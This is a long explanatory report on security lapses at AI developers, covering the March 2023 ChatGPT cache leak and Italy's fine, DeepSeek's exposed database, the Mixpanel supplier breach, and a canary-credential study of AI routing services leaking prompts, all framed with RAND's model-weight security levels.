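# Application-security failures at frontier AI developers and what they show about readiness for powerful systems

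## What is being protected, and how lapses are judged

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. Like any large internet company, they also run ordinary software, including sign-in pages, help forums, analytics tools, code repositories and test environments. Application security means protecting the software that users and staff work with against flaws and misconfiguration. Since March 2023, security lapses at these developers have repeatedly exposed user data, unreleased models or internal code. Banks and retailers have similar lapses, but AI developers also hold trained models whose theft could matter to national security.

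These events differ greatly in what was lost, who would want it and the chance of repairing the damage. News reports tend to call them all breaches, which is too broad a term.

### Four assets

The most familiar asset to protect is user data. A developer holds names, email addresses and payment details, as well as conversations in which people tell a chatbot about their health, their marriages and their employer's unreleased products. Fraudsters want the contact and payment details because these make a fake message convincing. Conversations interest a narrower set of people (a blackmailer, a business rival, an abusive partner, a government watching a dissident), most of whom care about a few particular accounts. Theft of user data harms the users but does not give the thief the model.

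Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever copies the file can run the model without its developer. Much of the later work on protecting them builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND that draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The study singles out the weights largely for economic reasons. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the data and research. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Nobody then restricts or monitors what the thief does with the model.

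Rival firms and criminals could also use such a file, but specialists worry most about states. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what the field most needs. Respondents rated a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as most important. The paper discloses that three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers. That affiliation bears more on the paper's proposals for audits and testing than on the deterrence strategy.

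Access to a restricted model is worth less to an intruder than a copy of it. A developer may limit a model to its own staff or a few approved outsiders, for example because it is very good at finding software vulnerabilities. Someone who gets in through a contractor's login can query the model but does not get a copy. Attackers would want the withheld capability, competitors would want to see how good the model is, and some people are just curious. The loss lasts only as long as the access, and the developer can monitor queries and close the account. However, RAND counts extraction and distillation, which reconstruct or imitate a model from its answers, among the ways to steal one, so heavy use that nobody notices can become theft.

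The last asset is internal code and research. Many software companies keep most of their code in a single repository, a monorepo, so one intrusion can reach much of it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, treat research know-how as an asset in its own right and cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide a single model that is ready to run. Using the method requires chips, data and engineers, so the likely beneficiaries are well-funded competitors and states, or someone who hopes to sell to them. Stolen code also shows how the company's other systems work, and programmers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in it.

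Developers can undo some losses more fully than others. A developer can stop a leak from a web page in minutes by taking the page offline. It cannot recover what strangers have already copied, but it can cancel passwords and keys and warn the people affected. It has no comparable remedy for stolen weights, because the file runs on any suitable hardware without contacting the developer's servers, every copy is as good as the original, and fixing the vulnerability does not affect copies already taken. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had "irreversibly leaked", and pointed to a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Stolen research cannot be recovered either, but it loses value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some techniques confer an advantage for only weeks and others for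 years.

Weights have one defensive advantage, their size. A frontier model takes up terabytes, whereas an important research idea may fit into a short conversation. Developers can therefore keep the weights in a few guarded places and set an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme meant to lengthen the time a covert theft takes from minutes or hours to days or years. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over such limits, and some thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. To protect research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means limiting each person or program to the information its work requires.

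### How to read a lapse

Judging a lapse starts with the entry point, meaning the control that failed. RAND lists 38 routes to a model's weights in nine categories, and several are mundane, such as a wrong setting, an exposed password, a forgotten second copy with weaker protection, or a supplier with too much access. The entry point matters because a company is responsible for finding its own wrong settings, but an unknown flaw in widely used software could catch even a careful company.

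The seriousness of a lapse also depends on the access gained. Reading one record is less serious than reading all of them, and running code on the machine is usually worse than either. An intruder may also use the trust between systems to move from a minor one to more valuable ones, which is called lateral movement. Single sign-on, which lets staff log in to several services with one account, can make that movement easier. Under RAND's rule, a flaw counts as a step towards the weights if it brings the attacker closer to them, even if several more steps remain. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions does not count.

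Companies and reporters quote the number of people affected more than any other figure. It is a fair measure for user data but nearly useless for the other assets, since a theft of weights might not affect any customer accounts. It can also blur the difference between records that were exposed and records that somebody viewed.

The time an exposure goes unnoticed is measured separately from the time between its report and its repair. A company that closes a hole an hour after hearing of it has responded well, but if the hole had been open for a year, its monitoring was poor. Discovery by the company's own staff reflects best on its monitoring. Discovery by researchers the company invited to look comes next, because inviting them was a precaution, followed by a report from a stranger and, worst, discovery by an attacker.

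Logs are easy to overlook, but they determine whether a company can tell if its systems were misused. Companies often announce that they have found "no evidence of misuse". That is a real finding if the logs record every access and cover the whole period. If the system kept no logs, or kept them for only 30 days of a six-month exposure, nobody can tell whether misuse occurred. RAND places an access log for sensitive assets at the lowest of its security levels and the logging of all sensitive interactions at the next, so missing logs are a failure of basic security. Even good logs may not reveal an intrusion, since by RAND's account most advanced persistent threats, which are patient, well-resourced intruders, go undiscovered for years.

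### What scores and bounties measure

Analysts usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a number from 0 to 10, with 9.0 and above labelled critical. The base score reflects how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected system and others connected to it. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database publishes only base scores, which don't account for whether anyone is currently attacking the flaw or what it would mean for a particular organisation. When a vendor announces a flaw but withholds the details, the database's staff assume the worst and enter a 10.0, so that score may just mean that little is publicly known about the flaw.

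Suppose two companies run the same forum software with the same flaw. One gives the forum its own separate accounts, while the other has employees log in with the account that opens their internal tools. The flaw's published CVSS base score is the same for both. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) objects more generally that a sound organisation and a fragile one can get the same score for the same flaw, and that the scores never show risk building up because analysts score each flaw in isolation. The objection is a little too strong for CVSS as a whole, which has optional "environmental" metrics for local circumstances, but it holds for the base score, which is the number the public usually sees.

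Other scoring systems do not clear things up much. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree covering exploitation, technical impact, ease of automation and harm to the mission or the public to recommend how urgently to act. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared these two, CVSS and a fourth system on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months. The four agreed very little, even on which flaws to rank highest. Some disagreement is expected because the systems measure different things. The EPSS result is harder to excuse. Of the flaws that attackers were later confirmed to have exploited, fewer than 20% had ever received a predicted chance above 50% beforehand. CVSS tended to rate the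 exploited flaws higher, so it has some value as a warning. However, all 600 flaws came from one vendor, and a folder that a company leaves open on its own servers often never gets a public score.

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. The payment mostly reflects the company's price list and where someone at the company placed the report on it, so it is a poor measure of danger, though people sometimes quote it as one. The same bug can earn more from one company than from another, and a serious hole in a supplier's tool may earn nothing because the tool is out of scope. The payment also doesn't show what the flaw would have been worth to an attacker. RAND similarly warns against judging security by what an attack would cost to develop, because a state that already owns the tools pays far less than that for one more operation. The existence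 of a programme is probably better evidence of a company's security than the size of any one payment, and RAND includes bounties among the measures for its second security level.

### RAND's five security levels

The levels describe how capable an attacker a developer can keep from stealing its weights. RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes by their skill and resources and defined one level for each:

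- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and more experienced ones who attack indiscriminately.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic efforts by professionals, such as a skilled individual hacker or a capable group for which the target is a low priority.
- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees and industrial spies.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 times a year.
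- SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most of the handful of operations to which the world's most capable states give top priority.

An operation in that last class might employ a thousand specialists for years and spend up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 not yet achievable. The levels are cumulative, and the step from SL2 to SL3 is easy to underrate because a company at SL2 has no assurance against its own employees. Experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but their views on the top two levels ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would suffice against anybody to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND offers the levels as a rough calibration tool, not a certificate. Strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, an attacker can steal a poorly guarded second copy of the weights however well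 the first is protected.

Not every model needs the highest level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that recommends level 2 for a model that could help people with modest resources work towards weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that such people are unlikely to be able to steal it. The same policy recommends level 4 for a model that could automate AI research, and adds that the whole field would have to adopt that level. The level a developer has actually reached is harder to establish from outside than the level its policy recommends.

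A company may also deliberately protect some things less than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who define a parallel set of five levels for research know-how, give the example of a developer that aims for level 4 for its weights but settles for level 2 for its research. A help forum could reasonably rank even lower. A flaw in a website may still be evidence about the protection of weights if the website lies on a path that leads to them. Even without such a path, it may be evidence if it reflects a company-wide lack of what RAND calls a security mindset, the habit of assuming that components will fail or be attacked and designing the whole system to stay secure anyway. People disagree about how much a single bug can prove about that habit.

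## ChatGPT shows users each other's data, March 2023

On 20 March 2023, when ChatGPT was less than four months old, several users reported seeing other people's conversation histories in their accounts (Paganini 2023, *OpenAI*). Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, published that Friday, and from the public bug records of redis-py, the open-source library at fault.

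### How a connection got out of step

Looking up a record in a main database is slow, so large websites keep copies of often-used records in a faster store called a cache. OpenAI's cache ran on Redis, an open-source program, and its web server communicated with Redis through a Python library called redis-py. To avoid opening a new connection for every lookup, the library keeps a pool of open connections, assigns one to each request and returns it to the pool afterwards.

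Redis does not label a response with the request it belongs to. The program using it relies on order alone, matching the next response to arrive with its latest request. OpenAI traced the leak to requests that its server cancelled after sending them but before reading the responses. Programs cancel requests for ordinary reasons, such as a time limit running out. After these cancellations, the connection went back into the pool with the unread response still on it. The next request sent over that connection, quite possibly for a different user, then received the response to the cancelled one.

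drago-balto, in *Off by 1*, a bug report to the library's maintainers, demonstrated the fault with a short script. The script stored the word "foo" under one name and "bar" under another, asked for the first and cancelled the request a thousandth of a second later. When it then asked for "bar", it received "foo". The next command, a routine check that Redis was responding, failed, and a fresh request for "foo" received the reply to that check. The connection stayed one answer behind from then on. The report proposed that the library close a connection whenever a program cancels a command on it, which discards the leftover answer.

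Most of these mix-ups expose nothing. If the server expects text and receives a number, it cannot use the answer and the user gets an error. OpenAI's users saw each other's data when the stray answer was of the expected type, because one person's list of chat titles has the same format as anyone else's. The fault had been in the library for some time and rarely caused trouble. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, however, OpenAI changed its server in a way that inadvertently caused a spike in cancelled requests, and each cancellation could make another connection return answers to the wrong requests.

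Other programmers had already reported related problems. On 7 February, merunes-goldman (2023) reported in *Aioredis cancellation of blocking operations stucks next operations* that cancelling some commands left later ones stuck. In an earlier thread, *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection*, a contributor complained that this kind of fault had come back twice, in versions 3.0 and 4.2. The participants disagreed about which layer of software should prevent it. Some wanted the library to close any connection on which a command had been interrupted, because the Redis protocol has no way to resynchronise. The contributor who had removed that safeguard thought this should be left to the code that borrows the connection, but accepted that adequate tests would probably have caught the regression.

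The library's maintainers needed two attempts to fix the bug. Version 4.5.3 fixed it only for pipelines, in which a program sends several commands as a batch. When someone asked on 24 March whether this was the ChatGPT bug, drago-balto confirmed that it was and said it still occurred in 4.5.3. The complete fix arrived in 4.5.4, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2023-46* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. OpenAI's statement that the bug "has now been fixed" was therefore a little early for other users of the library, though OpenAI had by then added its own protections.

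The two repairs led to two public vulnerability records with different CVSS base scores. Rapid7's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023) gives 3.7 for the first, a score based on the flaw being hard to exploit and revealing little. Wiz's *CVE-2023-28859* gives 6.5 for the second because it treats the flaw as easy to exploit and the exposure as large. Both records rate the effect on availability as none, although OpenAI had to switch ChatGPT off.

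### What reached the wrong people

OpenAI said some users saw titles from another active user's chat history. They may also have seen the first message of a new conversation if both users were active at about the same time. Even a title of a few words can reveal an illness or a legal problem.

OpenAI investigated further and found that the bug might also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time. The details were first and last name, email address, payment address, credit card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. The bug did not expose full card numbers.

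Some subscription confirmation emails generated in those hours went to the wrong people and showed the type and last four digits of someone else's card. A subscriber who opened the page for managing their subscription might also have seen another active subscriber's name, addresses and card details. OpenAI said both might have happened to a few people before 20 March, but it had not confirmed any cases.

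The 1.2% figure covers subscribers whose details might have been shown to another user. OpenAI believed that the number whose details were actually shown was extremely low, but it did not publish that number or the total number of subscribers on which the percentage was based. The people who saw the data had not been looking for it and had no practical way to choose whose data they saw, so the leak was nearly useless to a blackmailer or a government interested in particular accounts, however unpleasant it was for the people exposed.

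OpenAI took ChatGPT offline about nine hours after the faulty change and later restored everything except a few hours of chat history. It sent the library's maintainers a patch and notified the users who might have been affected. It also added a check that cached data matches the user who requested it, and made connection errors in its Redis systems less likely under extreme load. Staff had to combine several sources of data to work out whom to notify, and they improved the logs, which had evidently not been good enough to detect the fault or confirm that it had stopped. The company responded quickly and explained itself unusually well, but its monitoring looks weaker, since users were publicly reporting the problem before the shutdown.

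### The Italian case

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an inquiry after press reports of the bug, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). On 30 March 2023 it provisionally barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The bug had prompted the order, but most of the authority's concerns were not about it. The authority suspected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training models on it. It also objected to ChatGPT's false statements about people and to the lack of any age check.

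On 11 April the authority agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, including a proper privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, an age check and an information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI reported at the end of April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. The inquiry continued, and in November 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign.

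Only €320,000 of that sum, about 2%, related to the breach, and OpenAI was charged with failing to notify the Garante, not with having insecure software. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives companies 72 hours to report a breach to the competent authority unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI had reported the breach in time, but to the Irish authority. It was about to set up an Irish subsidiary and said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would pass the information on. The Garante replied that OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time of the breach, so the Irish authority was not competent and OpenAI should have notified the Garante directly. The Garante also took OpenAI's messages to affected users as a tacit admission that the risk was high, because the law requires such messages only in that case.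 OpenAI said it had sent them voluntarily.

The authority rated this violation as low in severity. The bug may have affected 440 people in Italy, the data were of an ordinary kind, and OpenAI fixed the fault quickly. Of the rest of the fine, €9 million was for failings over legal basis, transparency and age checks, and €5.68 million was for not running the 2023 information campaign as ordered. The closing order cites the GDPR's Article 32, on security, but this appears to be a mistake, because the charge and the breakdown of the fine concern Article 33, on notification.

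OpenAI said in a statement that the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Italy Fines OpenAI over ChatGPT Privacy Rules Breach*). It appealed, and in March 2025 a Rome judge suspended payment on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision.

The judgment depended on which country's authority had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its only EU establishment in one country deals mainly with that country's authority over cross-border processing. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, almost nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and that only continuing ones had to go to Ireland. The judge found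 no legal basis for this distinction and held that the Garante should have transferred the pending case.

OpenAI had raised ten objections, and because the first succeeded, the judge did not examine the other nine. One of those concerned the duty to notify the breach, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had told the right authority. The Cross-Border Data Forum (2026), which publishes legal commentary, thought the underlying findings were hard to contest on the merits, but it was referring to those on legal basis, transparency and age checks. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) has no entry after the annulment. The case therefore provides very little evidence for or against the security of OpenAI's software. The annulment did not clear OpenAI on the facts, and quoting €15 million as the fine for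 the March leak overstates that fine nearly fiftyfold.

### The dispute over a security mindset

Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, many of whom worry about risks from AI, discussed that question more directly. The original poster took the bug as evidence that OpenAI lacked a security mindset. In the poster's experience, this mindset is fairly uniform across a company, so if OpenAI was careless with user data, it probably also wasn't developing its AI systems with the care needed against determined attackers.

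One critic disagreed completely, arguing that the bug revealed nothing about OpenAI in particular because practically any organisation with a public website was as likely to be hit. The bug was in an old, actively maintained library from a project that programmers widely respect, so choosing better components would hardly have helped. To avoid it, the critic argued, OpenAI would have had to become an expert maintainer of all the outside code it used or give every user a separate database and server, neither of which is realistic.

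The rejoinder was that companies differ in what happens after a component fails. Google very probably uses Redis too, but it would be astonishing to find strangers' messages in Gmail. Similarly, few organisations had inspected the logging library log4j before researchers found a severe flaw in it in 2021, but the flaw affected some more than others. On this view, a company with a security mindset would take three fairly cheap precautions. It would check that a result belongs to the user who asked for it, delay library upgrades until the new versions have a track record, and test the whole application under load. The rejoinder included the concession that these habits are uncommon among startups and that their absence is only limited evidence.

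The bug records support the ownership check best. If each cached record identifies its owner, the server can compare that owner with the logged-in user before showing anything. A mismatch then produces an error instead of a leak, whatever went wrong in the library. OpenAI added such a check within days, so it was clearly feasible. That does not prove that other companies already had one, and checks often look obvious only after an accident they would have prevented.

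Delaying upgrades would probably have helped less. OSV lists versions from 4.2.0 onwards as affected, including the whole 4.3 series, so a company that waited a few months to upgrade could still have been running a faulty version. OpenAI also attributed the leak to a change in its own server, not to a new version of the library. Anyone following the library's bug tracker would have seen the 7 February report six weeks before the outage, but it described stuck commands and did not mention leaked data.

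It is harder to judge whether load testing would have caught the fault. A test that measured only speed might have shown extra errors, but an engineer could easily have blamed them on the heavy load. A test that simulated many users and frequent cancellations, and checked that each user received only their own data, would have had a good chance of exposing the fault. OpenAI's change would have helped such a test by making cancellations much more common.

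An engineer from the ride-hire company Lyft commented in the thread *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection* that the same kind of fault had hit the servers for Lyft's bikes and scooters. It took about a day to break one connection on one machine, and staff often just shut the machine down and moved on. The engineer eventually investigated, barred newer versions of the library and added a test to stop colleagues from upgrading without noticing the problem. The case supports the critic's point, because the fault reached another established technology company, but it also supports the rejoinder, because an attentive engineer could contain it with modest effort. Lyft didn't write a post-mortem, and there may well have been other cases that nobody published, so it is difficult to say how unusual OpenAI's was.

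### How far the inference goes

The disagreement comes down to how much more likely such a bug is at a firm with weak security than at one with strong security. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds that a firm is weak by this ratio gives the odds after hearing about the bug:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose that before the bug, a firm is equally likely to have weak or strong security, so the odds are 1 to 1. If 30% of weak firms and 20% of strong firms would have such a bug in a given period, the ratio is 1.5. The odds that the firm is weak become 1.5 to 1, and the probability rises from 50% to 1.5/2.5, or 60%. If only 3% of strong firms would have such a bug, the ratio is 10 and the probability rises to 10/11, or about 91%. On the critic's view, weak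 and strong firms are equally likely to have such a bug, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

The result also depends on the initial estimate. Someone who first put the chance that the firm was weak at 20% would raise it to 27% with the ratio of 1.5 and to 71% with the ratio of 10.

The two sides were also estimating ratios for different events. The critic meant the chance that a firm uses a library with this flaw, which is probably similar at weak and strong firms. The rejoinder concerned the chance that the flaw would expose one customer's data to another, which depends on the firm's other protections and should vary more. The second event is the better choice because it is what happened. But neither side gave figures on how many firms run ownership checks on cached data, and the Lyft case is a reason not to assume that well-run companies avoid such faults. A ratio of 2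 or 3, which would raise even odds to 67% or 75%, seems easier to defend than 10. A more basic error, such as the database that the Chinese developer DeepSeek left open to the internet, would justify a higher ratio.

All of these percentages concern the security of the web product. Getting from there to the protection of model weights takes a further step, which depends on how closely the two go together within a company. Suppose that 70% of firms with weak web security also protect their weights poorly, compared with 40% of firms with strong web security. Suppose too that the bug has no bearing on the weights except through what it reveals about the web side. Starting again from even odds on the web side, the results are:

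| Likelihood ratio of the bug | Chance that web security is weak | Chance that weights are poorly protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 50% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 58% |
| 10 | 91% | 67% |

Even the tenfold ratio, which makes the conclusion about the web team nearly certain, raises the figure for the weights by only 12 percentage points. That figure would not change at all if the two kinds of security were unrelated, while the 60% and the 91% would apply to the weights too if they always went together. The original poster, drawing on personal experience, said that security habits are fairly uniform across a company, which implies a fairly strong link between the two. Better support would be evidence about the weights themselves, such as an independent audit, or signs that the same staff, budget and sign-in system served both the website and the research machines.

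Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the bug gave anyone a path to the weights. It exposed stray records from a cache, and OpenAI did not list passwords or access keys among them. Under RAND's rule the leak would not count as a step towards the weights, so any inference about their security has to rest on what the leak shows about the company's culture. The Italian proceedings contain a competing explanation. OpenAI told the Garante that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not planned or expected to run a major consumer service. A website that grew far faster than its builders intended could easily have weaker protection than the machines that hold the models. The Garante rejected OpenAI's explanation as an excuse under privacy law and called the company's negligence serious, because OpenAI had launched a worldwide service without minimum compliance measures. A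 company willing to do that may also have neglected security in its research systems, but the leak of 20 March is weak evidence that it did.

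## User data left open outside the chat product

Users saw the March 2023 leak on their own screens, and some complained within hours. User data is also stored in places users never see, such as log databases, analytics suppliers' systems and the machines of companies that run other developers' models. A leak from one of these can last for months before any user has a chance to notice it.

### DeepSeek's open database

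In January 2025 DeepSeek was attracting worldwide attention with R1, a low-cost model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. The cloud security company Wiz checked how well DeepSeek had protected its internet-facing systems. Its researchers found about 30 public web addresses, most of which led to harmless things such as the chatbot, a status page and developer documentation. They then looked for services other than ordinary web pages and, within minutes of starting the search, reached a database at two of the addresses without needing a password.

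The database ran on ClickHouse, open-source software often used to store and analyse logs. One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They contained chat messages in plain text, API keys (the passwords that programs use to access a service), references to internal services and details of how DeepSeek organised its files. A single conversation can generate many entries, so the million is not a count of users, and Wiz did not estimate how many users the logs covered.

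Wiz said the exposure allowed "full database control", so an intruder could presumably have changed or deleted records as well as read them. Depending on the database's settings, the intruder might also have been able to copy passwords and other files from the server and use them to get further into DeepSeek's systems. Wiz looked only at what the database contained and did not test whether this would have worked.

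DeepSeek secured the database "promptly" after Wiz reported the exposure, though Wiz did not say how long this took. Wiz published its findings on 29 January (Fortune, 2025). The bigger unknown is how long the database had been open. The log went back about three weeks, but the exposure could have begun later than the log, or earlier if DeepSeek routinely deleted old entries. Other people may also have found the database, because Wiz used routine methods and many people were curious about DeepSeek at the time. DeepSeek could check this only if it kept access records where visitors to the database could not alter them.

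DeepSeek's network should have blocked outside connections to the database, and the database should have required a password. Either control would have kept Wiz out, but both failed. These were DeepSeek's own settings, and an outsider found the problem almost immediately, so the case is better evidence of weak everyday security than the ChatGPT leak. The keys in the logs might also have given access to other systems, though Wiz did not trace a path to the models. Stolen weights would have mattered less than usual here, because DeepSeek had already published R1's for anyone to download.

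### The breach at Mixpanel

A company can secure its own databases and still lose user data through a supplier. Mixpanel records how visitors use its customers' websites. OpenAI used it on platform.openai.com, the site where programmers manage their access to OpenAI's models. In November 2025 an attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a data set that included details of OpenAI's users. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) reports that the breach began with a fraudulent text message and that Mixpanel had more than 11,000 corporate customers.

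Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and told OpenAI that it was investigating. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) on 26 November. The announcement came 17 days after the discovery, but only one day after OpenAI could see whose details the attacker had taken.

The stolen data may have included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations (city, state and country), browsers, operating systems, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. OpenAI said the attacker did not get chats, API requests, usage data, passwords, API keys, payment details, identity documents or the tokens that keep a user logged in.

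OpenAI first described the people affected as API users. On 19 December it added that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the developer site. It said it had notified everyone affected, including these users, but it did not publish the total number.

OpenAI warned users to expect phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or other secrets. Programmers are attractive targets because their accounts hold API keys, and a message containing someone's correct organisation ID looks genuine. OpenAI recommended multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. It did not ask anyone to change passwords or keys, which seems right if the attacker had neither.

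The company removed Mixpanel from its live services and then stopped using it altogether. It also began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for them. The reviews probably matter more than dropping Mixpanel, since an employee of the next supplier could fall for the same kind of text message. Suppliers can also expose more than contact details. For example, outsiders reached Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor.

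The Mixpanel data were much less sensitive than DeepSeek's logs, but an attacker definitely stole them. The only people known to have viewed DeepSeek's logs were the researchers who reported the problem.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

A prompt can also pass through more companies than its sender expects, and each of them can read it. Many programmers use a router, such as OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models through one account. The router forwards each request to a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines. Resellers may handle the request between the router and the host, and some hosts pass requests on again.

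HD Moore, the creator of the security-testing tool Metasploit, investigated what happens to these prompts. He is chief research officer at Dragos, a US firm that protects industrial systems. Between July and November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts containing false secrets to AI services to see who would use the secrets. Dragos published the results on 19 November, and Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes them at length.

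The method relies on canary credentials, which are fake logins and keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. rud.is' *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026) describes a simple version in which decoy servers held files that seemed to contain cloud keys. The author received an alert whenever a thief tried one of the keys on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Dragos put its bait in prompts, each containing a web link, a fake login and a working AWS key to an empty account. Each secret went into only one request to one provider, so if anyone used it later, the researchers knew which request had leaked, when they had sent it and by what route.

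A researcher can look for the company at fault by comparing routes. Suppose resellers A and B sell access to the same model, and each can pass a request to host X or host Y. The researcher sends the same request by all four routes, with a different secret in each. If somebody later uses both secrets that went through host X, the leak is probably at X, because the two routes have no other company in common. If somebody uses the two that went through reseller A, then A is the likely source. Because one result could be a fluke, the researcher looks for a pattern across thousands.

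This works only if the researcher knows the routes, which resellers do not always disclose. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* says the team mapped roughly 2,000 routes by studying nested error messages and seeing which machines fetched images. Hundreds of them included a system the team could not identify.

The method misses anyone who reads a prompt but ignores the bait, so the number of leaks it finds is a minimum. It also doesn't show why somebody used a secret. A security program might open a link automatically to check it for malware, but someone who takes a key from a stranger's prompt, logs in to the cloud account and searches it for more passwords is almost certainly a thief.

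### Where the secrets turned up

Dragos found signs that intruders had broken into at least three hosting providers. In the worst case, they stole about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's services. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises an Ars Technica report, the intruders searched for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models, and added their own users so that they could come back.

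The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Moore concluded that the intruders were copying requests at the entry point to the host's systems. According to Under30CEO, none of the three companies knew about its breach until Dragos contacted them. Real customers' prompts had passed through the same machines, and Dragos thought the intruders had almost certainly copied those too.

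Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace for AI services, several resellers could read and keep their customers' prompts through the platform's standard logging. Moore compared identical requests sent through different resellers and concluded that some resellers had logged the prompts and passed data to people who then tried the test credentials in them.

Privacy settings often did not stop a Chinese AI laboratory's systems from visiting the secret links in requests sent to its models. UA.News reports that between July and October, the systems visited the links from more than half of all requests, and from about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention". This does not show that the settings caused the higher rate, since those requests may have taken different routes.

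Moore later identified the laboratory as MiniMax, a developer listed in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. The visits typically came from a connection in Singapore two or three days after the request. They occurred only when a host forwarded requests to MiniMax's cloud, not when the host ran MiniMax's models on its own machines.

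MiniMax replied that its security system had collected links from messages and opened some of them to check for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations, had stopped the practice and had deleted the stored addresses. It found no evidence in the requests it examined that anyone had disclosed conversations to third parties. An automatic check could explain the visits from Singapore. But by its own account, MiniMax had stored parts of prompts, and some of the customers had asked for nothing to be stored.

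The explanation fits another episode less well. One secret link appeared in a company chat on Feishu, a workplace messaging service, 24 days after Dragos sent it. Three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai then opened it within two minutes, according to The Sentinel's *Chinese AI Services Spark Security Concerns Over Confidential Data Access*. That looks like colleagues clicking a link one of them had posted. Dragos also detected attempts to download private code collections mentioned in requests to MiniMax, but could not tell who made them or whether they succeeded. MiniMax addressed neither matter in its statement.

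The hosts' own accounts confirm that prompts were leaking and give several different causes. OpenRouter, which said nobody had breached its own systems, removed three hosts. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, both drawing on the technology site BleepingComputer, name them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the three. All agree that these companies published disclosures, which ENTER.CO describes as follows:

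| Company | Cause it gave | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a login for a code repository, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts | Some from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server and obtained credentials from it | Some from 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent requests to MiniMax's own service | Some from 28 May to 11 November |

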